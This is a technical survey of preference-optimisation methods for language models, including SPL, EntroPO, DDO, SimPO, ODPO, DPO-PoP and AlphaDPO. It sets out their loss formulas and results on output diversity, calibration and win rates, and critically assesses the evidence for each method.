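SPL's gradient also makes it more sensitive to some wrong labels. A κ above 1 raises the target margin on pairs that the reference model ranks against the label. In Yuan and colleagues' example of such a pair, κ = 2 would raise the gradient factor from DPO's 0.12 to 0.27. The stronger update helps to correct the reference model if the label is right, but does more damage if the label is wrong. Flipped labels are more common than average among such pairs whenever the reference model ranks answers better than chance, although the excess may be small because reference models often disagree with correct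 labels too. None of SPL's experiments added wrong labels, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

### Why high temperatures garble text

For an ideal policy, κ acts as a temperature on whole answers. Slocum and colleagues compared κ with ordinary token-by-token temperature by asking models for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model often reused the same doctor's name and family relationship. Sampling from it at a temperature of 1.4 increased variety but also produced many strings that aren't words. SPL with κ = 2 increased variety by a similar amount with far fewer such errors.

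Raising the token-level temperature damages long answers because the risk of a nonsensical token accumulates. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, 18% of 200-token answers contain at least one. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1%, 87% do. Each bad token also becomes part of the text that the model has to continue.

Slocum and colleagues credit SPL's advantage partly to whole-answer temperature keeping the best answers the most likely, but that can't be the full explanation. If each token's probabilities didn't depend on the tokens before it, whole-answer and per-token temperature would be identical, and SPL's ideal policy at κ = 2 would be as garbled as DPO's sampled at a temperature of 2. Tokens do depend on earlier ones, but a long answer has so many places for a stray token that strong flattening should still produce plenty of nonsense. Yet the trained SPL models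 never wrote mostly nonsense, even at κ = 11, whereas DPO's output was nearly always incoherent at temperatures above 1.5.

A more likely explanation is that training stops well short of the ideal policy. The loss compares answers from the dataset, which are mostly fluent, so training does little to raise the probability of garbled text. If so, SPL's coherence comes from how models learn from pairs, and a given κ flattens the distribution less than the formula for the ideal policy implies.

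### Diversity and quality in chat

For their main chat experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on Anthropic-HH with β = 0.1 and eight values of κ from 1 to 11. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 test prompts.

They measured diversity by the distance between the answers' embeddings (numerical representations) and by GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how far the answers disagreed and how much their content differed. They measured quality by the win rate on Arena-Hard (again judged by GPT-4o-mini), the score from a reward model trained on Anthropic-HH, and the cross-entropy with the reference model. Pairing each of the three diversity measures with each of the three quality measures gives nine trade-off curves.

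SPL had a better curve than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine cases. It was also compared with sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens, which let a developer raise the temperature with less risk. One of these, min-p, drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. SPL beat all of these rules in six of the nine cases. A developer who already uses min-p therefore has less to gain from SPL than one who uses only ordinary temperature.

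The content rating is a flawed measure of diversity. GPT-4o-mini rated answers as less diverse at the highest temperatures and often gave poor answers low diversity ratings. The cross-entropy is also an odd measure of quality, because it gives better scores to answers that resemble the reference model's, whether or not they are good.

In a smaller experiment on political opinions, each model wrote 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o-mini rated every response on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. For the median statement, SPL with κ = 2 and DPO at a temperature of 1.4 had a similar spread of opinions, and both had a wider spread than ordinary DPO. A wide spread does not mean that a model's answers match public opinion, because a model that argued each side half the time would have a wide spread even on a question where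 90% of people agree. Slocum and colleagues did not compare any model's answers with the distribution of opinion in a population, so the claim that SPL can represent people proportionally rests on the theory.

### Hard mathematics problems

Diversity helps most when a problem needs an approach that the model seldom tries. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem where 60% of preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither approach, DPO's ideal policy would use coordinates in about one attempt in 59. At κ = 1.2, it would use them in about one in 30. A small increase in κ can be useful to someone who draws 128 samples, even though it would barely show in a single answer.

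To test this, they started from a Mistral-7B model already fine-tuned on chat data and trained it on UltraFeedback, following the Zephyr recipe but with β = 0.1 instead of 0.01, which improved problem-solving. They sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and divided the problems by difficulty. For GSM8K, a problem counted as hard if Mistral-Instruct-7B needed more than 64 attempts to solve it. The percentages below are the shares of problems with at least one correct solution among the 128:

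| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | DPO, temperature 1.2 | SPL, κ = 1.1 | SPL, κ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

SPL had the best score on the hard problems in both GSM8K and MATH, but with a different κ for each. On hard GSM8K problems, κ = 1.2 did worse than plain DPO. The gains over DPO at a temperature of 1.1 were 4.3 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH. The results have no error bars, and each difficulty group contains only part of the 200 problems, so the MATH gain could easily be chance. On medium problems, plain DPO was best in both datasets.

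When Slocum and colleagues combined each method with min-p sampling, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL on hard MATH problems. They expect SPL to have a clearer advantage on harder problems with more samples, where more diversity is useful.

These results seem to conflict with Omura and colleagues' finding that lower values of κ gave better pass@k on GSM8K. But SPL helped only on the hard problems, and an average over all problems can hide that gain. Omura and colleagues also used a smaller β (0.01), so their entropy weight at κ = 1.1 was 0.011, a tenth of SPL's at the same κ. A value of κ that works with one β may therefore not work with another.

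### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. Slocum and colleagues tested calibration on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They used the same training setup as for mathematics and took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D as its confidence.

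DPO worsened the starting model's calibration. Raising κ reversed this, and the SPL models soon became better calibrated than the starting model while keeping about the same accuracy as DPO. Values of κ slightly above 1 gave higher accuracy than DPO on both sets.

This is useful evidence that κ reduces overconfidence, but weak evidence for changing the training loss. Each answer is a single token, so whole-answer temperature and ordinary temperature are the same. A developer could divide a DPO model's log-probabilities by a constant greater than 1 after training, which would lower its confidence without changing which letter ranks first. Slocum and colleagues note that ordinary temperature works well for single-token choices.

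### EntroPO: coding agents

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that fix software bugs. Its method, EntroPO, trains on pairs of trajectories, each a full record of one attempt, with the agent's commands, their output and the final change to the code. If one attempt passes the bug's tests and another fails, the passing one becomes the chosen trajectory. Because these labels depend on whether the code works, EntroPO largely avoids SPL's difficulty in separating minority opinions from mistakes.

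The objective is the usual reward with a KL penalty of weight γ, plus an extra entropy bonus of weight λ. The KL penalty already contains entropy with weight γ, so the total entropy weight is ζ = γ + λ. The loss for a chosen trajectory τ_w and a rejected one τ_l is

−log σ( ζ · log[π_θ(τ_w)/π_θ(τ_l)] − γ · log[π_ref(τ_w)/π_ref(τ_l)] ).

Each log-probability is a sum over turns, counting only the text the agent wrote. This is the SPL loss with γ written as β and ζ/γ as κ. The extension to many turns relies on a deterministic environment, where the same command in the same state always returns the same output. In a random environment, some of a trajectory's reward would depend on chance, and the derivation would not give this formula. Yu and colleagues also made a version based on KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single examples marked good or bad.

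They argue that the entropy term favours solutions that are correct but rare. For the ideal policy π*,

log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y)/ζ − (1 − 1/κ) · log π_ref(y|x) − log Z(x).

The middle term disappears in DPO, where κ is 1. When κ is above 1, the term gives the rarer of two equally rewarded solutions a larger boost. But Yu and colleagues used γ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.11, so κ was only 1.1. If one correct solution is 100 times as likely as another under the reference model, a κ of 1.1 lowers that ratio to 66.

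The middle term doesn't contain the reward, so it makes rare failures more likely as well as rare successes. The larger entropy weight also reduces the effect of correctness. At these settings, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a solution's odds by about 8,900, down from 22,000 with ζ = γ = 0.1. The formula therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that EntroPO promotes diversity "specifically among correct solutions".

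Yu and colleagues tested four models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They first fine-tuned each model on successful attempts by GLM-4.5, a stronger model, and then applied EntroPO. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved by the DPO version of EntroPO, averaged over three runs. For the last column, the agent made 16 attempts at each issue and a selector chose one to submit.

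| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | EntroPO | EntroPO, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 51.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 57.5 |

The KTO version of the 30-billion-parameter model did slightly better, scoring 59.4% with 16 attempts. At the time, only open models more than ten times its size ranked above it.

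Most of these gains can't be said to be due to the entropy term. Preference training without the term also beat fine-tuning, and a selector can improve the results of any model that gets 16 attempts. M-DPO, an earlier multi-turn version of DPO with no extra entropy, is the relevant comparison. On the 30-billion-parameter model, EntroPO did better than M-DPO even with one attempt, and its lead grew with more attempts, as one would expect if its attempts were more varied. When Yu and colleagues instead raised the temperature of the multi-turn KTO model, its results did not improve, and they got worse above 0.9.

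The selector first removes attempts that didn't finish, failed existing tests or received very low scores from a trained verifier. From the rest, it chooses the attempt with the most steps on SWE-bench Verified but the fewest on SWE-bench Lite, a related test. Yu and colleagues justify this difference by saying that Lite's problem descriptions are vaguer, but they also cite their own observations, so they may have fitted the rule to the benchmarks. On Lite, choosing the fewest steps gave 49.2%, against 47.1% for a random choice among the remaining attempts.

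They also measured diversity directly, by comparing the model's internal representations of ten attempts at each problem. Average similarity was 0.91 with M-DPO and 0.86 with EntroPO. But they used Qwen3-4B, which resolved only about 5% of issues with EntroPO, so nearly all the attempts were failures. The measurement is therefore almost no evidence of whether EntroPO finds more kinds of correct solution.

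### Flattening only the successes

In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid making rare failures more likely by choosing which answers should share the probability. Their method, DDO, starts from an agent's successful attempt at a task. It returns to as many as five points in that attempt, uses a larger expert model to propose up to three different actions at each, and has the expert finish the task after each one. This gives alternatives from the same situation, each with a known outcome.

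DDO uses the ordinary DPO loss when a success is paired with a failure. When both answers are successes, it sets a target ratio between their probabilities, which is the reference model's ratio raised to a power between 0 and 1 (0.5 by default). If the reference model favours one success over another by 4 to 1, the default target is 2 to 1. SPL with κ = 2 would flatten the reference model's odds by the same amount, but for every pair of answers, including failures.

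Pairs of two successes initially have only a weak effect on training. With β = 0.1, the 2-to-1 target corresponds to a preference probability of 48%, and the model starts at 50%. The initial gradient factor is about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a success paired with a failure. The effect grows if other training pairs make the model favour one of the two successes over the other, so these pairs may mainly limit the loss of variety.

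Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of grid-world puzzles and an online-shopping simulation. DDO's average success rate across the three was 76%, compared with 68% for DPO and 66% for the fine-tuned reference model. To measure diversity, they divided the number of distinct successful strategies by the number of attempts. DDO scored 0.40, the reference model 0.36 and DPO 0.31. Sampling from the DPO model at a temperature of 1.5 raised its diversity score to 0.39, but its success rate was 67%.

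That measure rises with the success rate as well as with variety. Dividing it by the success rate gives a rough figure for distinct strategies per success, which is 0.53 for DDO, 0.55 for the reference model and 0.46 for DPO. This suggests that DDO made the agent more successful while keeping most of the reference model's variety, whereas DPO lost some of it.

The tests were small. In the shopping simulation, the gain from 26% to 36% meant five more successes in 50 sessions. Ko and colleagues compared DDO with four other diversity-aware or tie-aware methods but not with SPL or EntroPO. DDO also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state and try something else, which rules out many real tasks.

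### Where post-training loses diversity

SPL and EntroPO assume that the preference loss is a major cause of uniform answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) only partly supports that assumption. The researchers studied the checkpoints released after each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL), but with different data. On each of 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured the average distance in meaning between them. The table shows how much diversity each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

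| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Fine-tuning removed more diversity than DPO in both versions. Think's fine-tuning data came from only two teacher models, which probably explains much of its steep loss. Instruct's fine-tuning began from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity. Its data came from a wider range of sources and restored some of that diversity.

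DPO's effect depended on the diversity left after fine-tuning. It removed over a third of that diversity in Instruct but only about a tenth in Think. On XSum, a news-summarisation task, Instruct's score fell from 0.28 to 0.08 during DPO, but on GSM8K it rose from 0.11 to 0.14. The preference data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function. Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's narrowing partly to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, although DPO's loss corresponds to forward KL.

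Losing some of this diversity did no harm, because it consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on IFEval, about 60% on mathematics, and under 10% on the programming tasks in HumanEval. A method that restores diversity without regard to correctness could therefore undo an improvement on programming tasks.

In principle, a κ above 1 can compensate for diversity lost before preference training, because it flattens the odds that the policy inherits from the fine-tuned model. But the effect is mild at κ = 1.1, and broader fine-tuning data might help more.

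Karouzos and colleagues still think that a change in the training algorithm may be necessary, because Think and Instruct ended with similar diversity despite their different data. They did not train either version with another preference loss. A third group of models, which had neither fine-tuning nor DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity but solved only 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Replacing DPO with SPL in the Instruct pipeline, with everything else unchanged, would test more directly how much the preference loss reduces diversity.

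## ODPO and preferences over preferences: margins set by the strength of a preference

The entropy methods give each pair a target margin only as a side effect, and its size depends on how likely each answer is under the reference model. Two methods from 2024 add one deliberately. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, while ODPO (DPO with an offset) uses a larger margin when one answer is much better than the other. Preferences over preferences, a 2025 method, has the same aim as ODPO but replaces numerical scores with judgments about which of two preferences is stronger.

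### SimPO: one margin for every pair

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, start from a mismatch between DPO's reward and the way a model generates text. The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so a DPO model can give the chosen answer the higher reward and still find the rejected answer more likely. On UltraFeedback, this happened with almost half of the training pairs that the DPO model ranked correctly. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. Its loss for one pair is

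−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens and γ is the target margin. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the target is a difference of 0.5 in average log-probability, which makes the chosen answer's tokens typically 1.65 times as likely as the rejected answer's.

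In four setups based on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's. The margin's share of that gain varied. With a Mistral model that Meng and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 15.1%, and setting the margin γ to zero cut SimPO's score to 16.8%. With Mistral-Instruct, SimPO led DPO by 5.3 points, and the same change lowered its score by only 1.2. Removing the division by length lowered SimPO's score far more, to well below DPO's with both models.

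As SimPO's margin γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that, because SimPO's loss has no reference model, a policy could in principle reach a low loss while writing degenerate text, although they did not see this with well-tuned settings.

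### ODPO: a margin from the gap in scores

A single margin ignores how much better the chosen answer is, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that this information can matter. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Labels that record only which answer is better are the same regardless of which gap in quality is larger, so no training method can use them to determine which model is better overall.

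ODPO gets this information from scores, which can come from a reward model, a classifier or human raters. Its loss is

−log σ(ρ − m), with m = α · f(g),

where g is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, f is an increasing function, and α sets how much the gap counts. Setting α = 0 gives DPO.

Amini and colleagues derive the loss by treating the perceived quality of each answer as its implicit reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, so the chosen answer has the higher perceived quality with probability σ(ρ), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Its perceived quality is higher by more than m with probability σ(ρ − m), and ODPO maximises this probability.

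σ(ρ − m) is the probability that the chosen answer leads by more than m, not the probability of the recorded label. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) make this point about their own margin loss in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, and it applies equally to ODPO. If ρ and m are both 1, the chosen answer leads by more than 1 in 50% of cases, the rejected answer does so in 12%, and neither does in the other 38%. A full statistical model of graded preferences would have to give those remaining cases a probability too, so ODPO's loss is a plausible design rather than a consequence of the Bradley–Terry model.

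Amini and colleagues set m = log g in their main experiments, where g is the gap. The loss simplifies to log(1 + g · e^(−ρ)), which is DPO's loss when g = 1. When g is below 1, m is negative, so the pair needs less separation than under DPO. The gradient factor at the start of training is g/(1 + g), which is 0.67 for a gap of 2 and 0.09 for a gap of 0.1.

The first ODPO experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored each review between 0 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, which gives a target margin of −0.69 or lower. The largest possible target for any pair was 0.69. ODPO therefore worked more by reducing the push on close pairs than by driving clear pairs further apart.

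Amini and colleagues trained models at many values of β and looked for those that no other model beat on both positivity and closeness to the reference model. ODPO produced all of these models with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. When they used the raw gap instead of its logarithm as the margin, the model moved more than twice as far from the reference model to reach the same positivity. In a similar experiment on toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, whereas DPO barely reduced it.

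In the sentiment experiment, the same classifier chose the better answer, set the margin and graded the result. The experiment shows that ODPO can make good use of accurate scores, but most applications don't have them. The summarisation experiment is closer to ordinary practice, because people had rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% clearly differs from an even split.

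### Two pairs under each loss

Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 5, and the chosen answer scores 0.5 higher than the rejected one in one pair and 3 higher in another. None of these losses has a hard threshold, but the gradient factor falls to 0.1 once the reward margin is 2.2 above the target. The pair then has little further effect on training, so that point is a useful measure of the separation each loss requires.

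| Loss | Target, weak pair | Target, strong pair | Separation, weak pair | Separation, strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| ODPO, m = g | 0.5 | 3 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| ODPO, m = log g | −0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

SimPO's numbers are in different units because its reward is an average per token. With β = 2, its separation of 3.2 is a difference of 1.6 in average log-probability. For DPO and ODPO with β = 0.1, a separation of 5.2 corresponds to a shift of 52 in the log-odds between two whole answers, relative to the reference model, compared with 22 for a separation of 2.2. Using the raw gap therefore pushes the policy much further on strong pairs, while the logarithm lets training slow down early on weak ones.

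### Comparing two preferences

A drawback of numerical scores is that two raters who agree on which answer is better may still disagree about how much better it is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler judgment, in which an annotator looks at two preference pairs, usually with different prompts, and picks the one with the bigger difference in quality. The idea comes from MACBETH, a decision-analysis method from the 1990s that builds numerical scales from comparisons of differences.

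If pair s is stronger than pair t, the quality gap in t is a lower bound for the gap in s. The method, called DPO-PoP, therefore uses the model's reward margin on the weaker pair as the target for the stronger one:

−log σ( ρ_s − sg[ clip(ρ̂_t, 0, 10) ] ).

Here sg is a stop-gradient, which makes each comparison train only the stronger pair. Without it, lowering ρ_t would reduce the loss as effectively as raising ρ_s, so the model could learn to prefer the rejected answer in the weaker pair. If ρ_s is 1 and the target is 0.4, the gradient factor is 0.35, compared with 0.27 under DPO.

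Clipping keeps the target between 0 and 10. When Chittepu and colleagues left it unbounded, the loss fluctuated and sometimes exploded, probably because raising one pair's margin also raises the target for any stronger pair compared with it, so targets can rise together. The lower limit stops a weaker pair that the model ranks wrongly from pulling the target below DPO's. The hat on ρ̂_t marks a slow-moving copy of the policy, which keeps targets from changing too quickly.

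The labels supply only an order, and the policy determines the size of the target. The same is true in AlphaDPO, which uses the model's own probabilities and no strength labels. An order is enough to settle the two-prompt problem if the larger quality gap matters more, but it can't show whether one large gap outweighs two smaller ones.

Chittepu and colleagues first derived the labels from UltraFeedback's scores. The dataset's roughly 60,000 pairs allow 1.8 billion comparisons, but they used only 120,000, two per pair, and chose them in two ways. Iterative sampling trains on every pair twice, each time against a weaker one. Random sampling draws two pairs and trains on the stronger one, so it weights pairs by strength as well as giving them margins. A pair stronger than 90% of the others enters training nine times as often as one stronger than 10%.

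The researchers also tried labels from GPT-4.1, using 5,000 pairs. The prompt defined a strong preference as one where the chosen answer is clearly better, gave a worked example and allowed ties. GPT-4.1 labelled 7.9% of comparisons as ties, and the researchers discarded these. Its labels matched the order of UltraFeedback's score gaps in 75.4% of the rest.

No human annotators took part, so these experiments can't show whether people find such comparisons, which require reading two prompts and four answers, easier than scoring. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) offers some indirect support for comparisons from a study of image aesthetics, where five raters agreed more when comparing images than when rating them separately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 against 0.306, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But comparing two images is much simpler than comparing two preferences.

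### Better ranking or better text

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and six random seeds. Ranking accuracy is the share of UltraFeedback test pairs for which the model gives the chosen answer the higher implicit reward. RewardBench measures the same ability on other data. Each model's generated answers were compared with plain DPO's using UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. All figures are percentages.

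| Method | Ranking accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Score gap as margin | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Score gap as pair weight | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

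Iterative sampling gave by far the best ranking accuracy but worse text than random sampling. It ranked more of the weak pairs correctly and fewer of the strong ones, and mistakes on strong pairs probably do more harm when the model generates text. The extra accuracy did not come from information about which preferences were stronger. When Chittepu and colleagues flipped half of the comparison labels at random, which removes all their information, the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly. SimPO with a large γ similarly had higher ranking accuracy but worse text, so ranking accuracy is a poor way to choose a margin for a model that generates text.

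Chittepu and colleagues explain the split with a bound on ranking errors, which they present only as intuition. The bound depends on the sum of 1/m² over training pairs, where m is a pair's target margin. One pair with a target of 0.1 adds as much to this sum as 100 pairs with a target of 1, which would favour random sampling because it trains less on weak pairs. However, the bound assumes a linear reward and fixed, positive margins. DPO-PoP's clipping allows targets of zero, which make the bound infinite.

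With random sampling, DPO-PoP wrote better text than plain DPO, but its lead over margins taken directly from the scores was small, and the error ranges for the two UltraRM win rates overlap. The gap was wider with GPT-4.1's labels, where DPO-PoP beat DPO in 62.2% of comparisons and score-based margins beat it in 56.9%. On RewardBench's safety questions, DPO-PoP scored 81.9% to DPO's 71.5% with the full dataset, but 62.5% to DPO's 64.1% with GPT-4.1's labels.

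Longer training may account for part of the gain on small datasets, because using two comparisons per pair doubles the number of training steps. On the full dataset, Chittepu and colleagues trained the other methods for twice as long, and none matched DPO-PoP's win rate. They did not report this check for small datasets, where extra steps are more likely to help. In a separate experiment with 7,500 pairs, random DPO-PoP with one comparison per pair took about as many steps as the other methods and won 57% of the time, compared with 60% for score-based margins. Its win rate rose to 71% with two comparisons per pair and 77% with four. The paper's headline lead of 17 points in this setting therefore comes from comparing DPO-PoP with a method trained for about a quarter as many steps.

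### How reliable strength scores are

Human ratings of preference strength are noisy. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which three to five annotators usually judged each pair and said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better. Their agreement on direction and strength was only moderate, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, then dropped pairs with widely spread ratings or an average near zero. Some of that rise is automatic, because the filter selects ratings that agree.

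Using a reward model avoids disagreements between raters but introduces other problems. Wang and colleagues note that scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no fixed scale and are meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. One of their models gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. *InfAlign* (2024) examined a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that the relation between an answer's score and its rank among 100 answers varied from prompt to prompt. ODPO uses the same rule to turn score gaps into margins for every prompt, so this variation can distort its margins. *CHARM* (2025) found that a reward model overvalued answers from certain language models relative to human preferences, so a large gap may partly reflect which model wrote the answer.

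Score gaps still carry some information. *WildReward* (2026) kept only pairs with a large gap on a reward-model benchmark and found that the gap reliably indicated the model's confidence. A large gap is therefore a reason to trust the label, but it doesn't prove that one answer is much better, since even a typing error can make the choice clear. For image generation, *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces raw scores with each sample's average win rate against samples from the original model, which puts different reward models on the same bounded scale.

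### When the margin is wrong

An overestimated gap causes the most trouble when the label is also wrong. For a pair with a flipped label and a reward margin of −2, DPO's gradient factor is already 0.88, and a target of 3 raises it only to 0.99. The larger effect comes later, because training keeps pushing the model towards the worse answer until the reward margin is around 5.2 instead of 2.2. If the target is the logarithm of the score gap, a small gap can protect against a wrong label. With a gap of 0.1, the factor for the same flipped pair is 0.42. Close pairs are probably the most likely to have wrong labels, which may be partly why the logarithm worked better in Amini and colleagues' experiments.

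The logarithm also limits errors of scale. A reward model like the one Wang and colleagues describe can produce a gap of 20. With β = 0.1, using that gap directly as the margin would set a target of 200 for the shift in log-odds, whereas using its logarithm would set a target of 30.

Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO-PoP with two kinds of errors in its strength labels. Flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random lowered win rates. In the second test, flips were more likely when two pairs had similar score gaps, and a higher temperature added more noise. The win rate of DPO-PoP's random version did not fall in this test, and rose from 56% at a temperature of 1 to 59% at 16. They conclude that the method is robust to realistic mistakes. But at a temperature of 16 the labels are close to random, since even two pairs whose gaps differ by 4 points keep the correct label only 56% of the time.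 The strength labels may have contributed little to the win rate in those runs, which is hard to reconcile with the harm from random flips.

### Fixed and strength-based margins compared

Other researchers have found less benefit from strength-based margins than the papers that introduced them reported. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on their filtered human ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, plain DPO scored 40.4%, strength-based margins 41.1% and strength-based weights 41.0%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. The three methods also scored about the same on Arena-Hard. When they trained reward models from scratch instead of policies, weighting by strength raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%, while margins made no difference overall. Chittepu and colleagues found that margins worked better than weights for generated text, so neither approach has a consistent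 advantage.

Khorasani and colleagues compared several methods on HelpSteer3, a dataset with human ratings of preference strength. They used a reward model to compare each method's answers to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO. The table shows win rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with margins from ratings | 50.6 (47.2–53.9) | 54.8 (51.4–58.2) |
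| ODPO | 51.4 (47.9–54.8) | 52.8 (49.4–56.2) |
| SimPO | 51.2 (47.7–54.8) | 58.9 (55.6–62.4) |
| Khorasani and colleagues' method | 61.5 (58.1–64.8) | 65.3 (62.0–68.6) |

With the smaller model, neither fixed nor strength-based margins clearly beat DPO. With the larger model, SimPO had the highest win rate of the three earlier methods, though this may be due to its division by length rather than its single margin. On AlpacaEval, however, SimPO scored 15.3% against DPO's 16.4%.

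Khorasani and colleagues' method combines margins m from ratings with division by length and a learned scale q for each prompt. The loss uses (ρ − m)/q, where q lies between 0.5 and 2. A larger q leaves the margin unchanged but makes the loss less sensitive to a shortfall. Fixing q at 1 cut the larger model's win rate from 65.3% to 56.6%, slightly below SimPO's, so most of the gain came from the prompt scale rather than the strength ratings. The scale may correct for ratings that mean different things on different prompts, but it could also reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to fit it. The results come from one training seed, and the researchers did not fully retune the competing methods.

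## AlphaDPO: margins set by the model's own probabilities

*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives each pair its own target margin, but it needs no scores or judgments of preference strength. It computes the margin from the policy and reference model probabilities that DPO already uses. It starts from SimPO, which uses the same margin for every pair and no reference model, and raises the margin on the pairs that training has already separated most.

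### From an implicit reference model to the loss

Wu and colleagues keep DPO's loss but replace the reference model with an implicit one:

π̂_ref(y|x) = U(y|x) · (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^α.

U is a uniform distribution, and α is a small number, 0.05 or 0.2 in the main experiments (it has nothing to do with ODPO's α). The ratio is above 1 for answers that training has made more likely. The product doesn't sum to 1, but the missing constant cancels, as in DPO. Substituting the product into DPO's loss gives

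−log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)] − γ − α · M ),

where γ = β · log[U(y_w|x)/U(y_l|x)] and M is DPO's reward margin ρ under another name. The final loss divides the policy's log-probabilities by answer length, as SimPO does, and rescales M:

−log σ( u − sg[γ + α · M*] ), with u = (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x).

M* is M minus its mean over the training data, divided by its standard deviation, and sg is a stop-gradient. Setting α = 0 gives SimPO.

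A pair gets a larger target if training has moved the policy towards the chosen answer more than it has for the average pair, and a smaller one if the policy has moved less or towards the rejected answer. With the settings listed for Llama-3-8B, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the average pair has a target of 0.6, and pairs one standard deviation above and below have targets of 0.8 and 0.4. The effect on training is mild. If u is 0.6 for all three pairs, their gradient factors are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.45.

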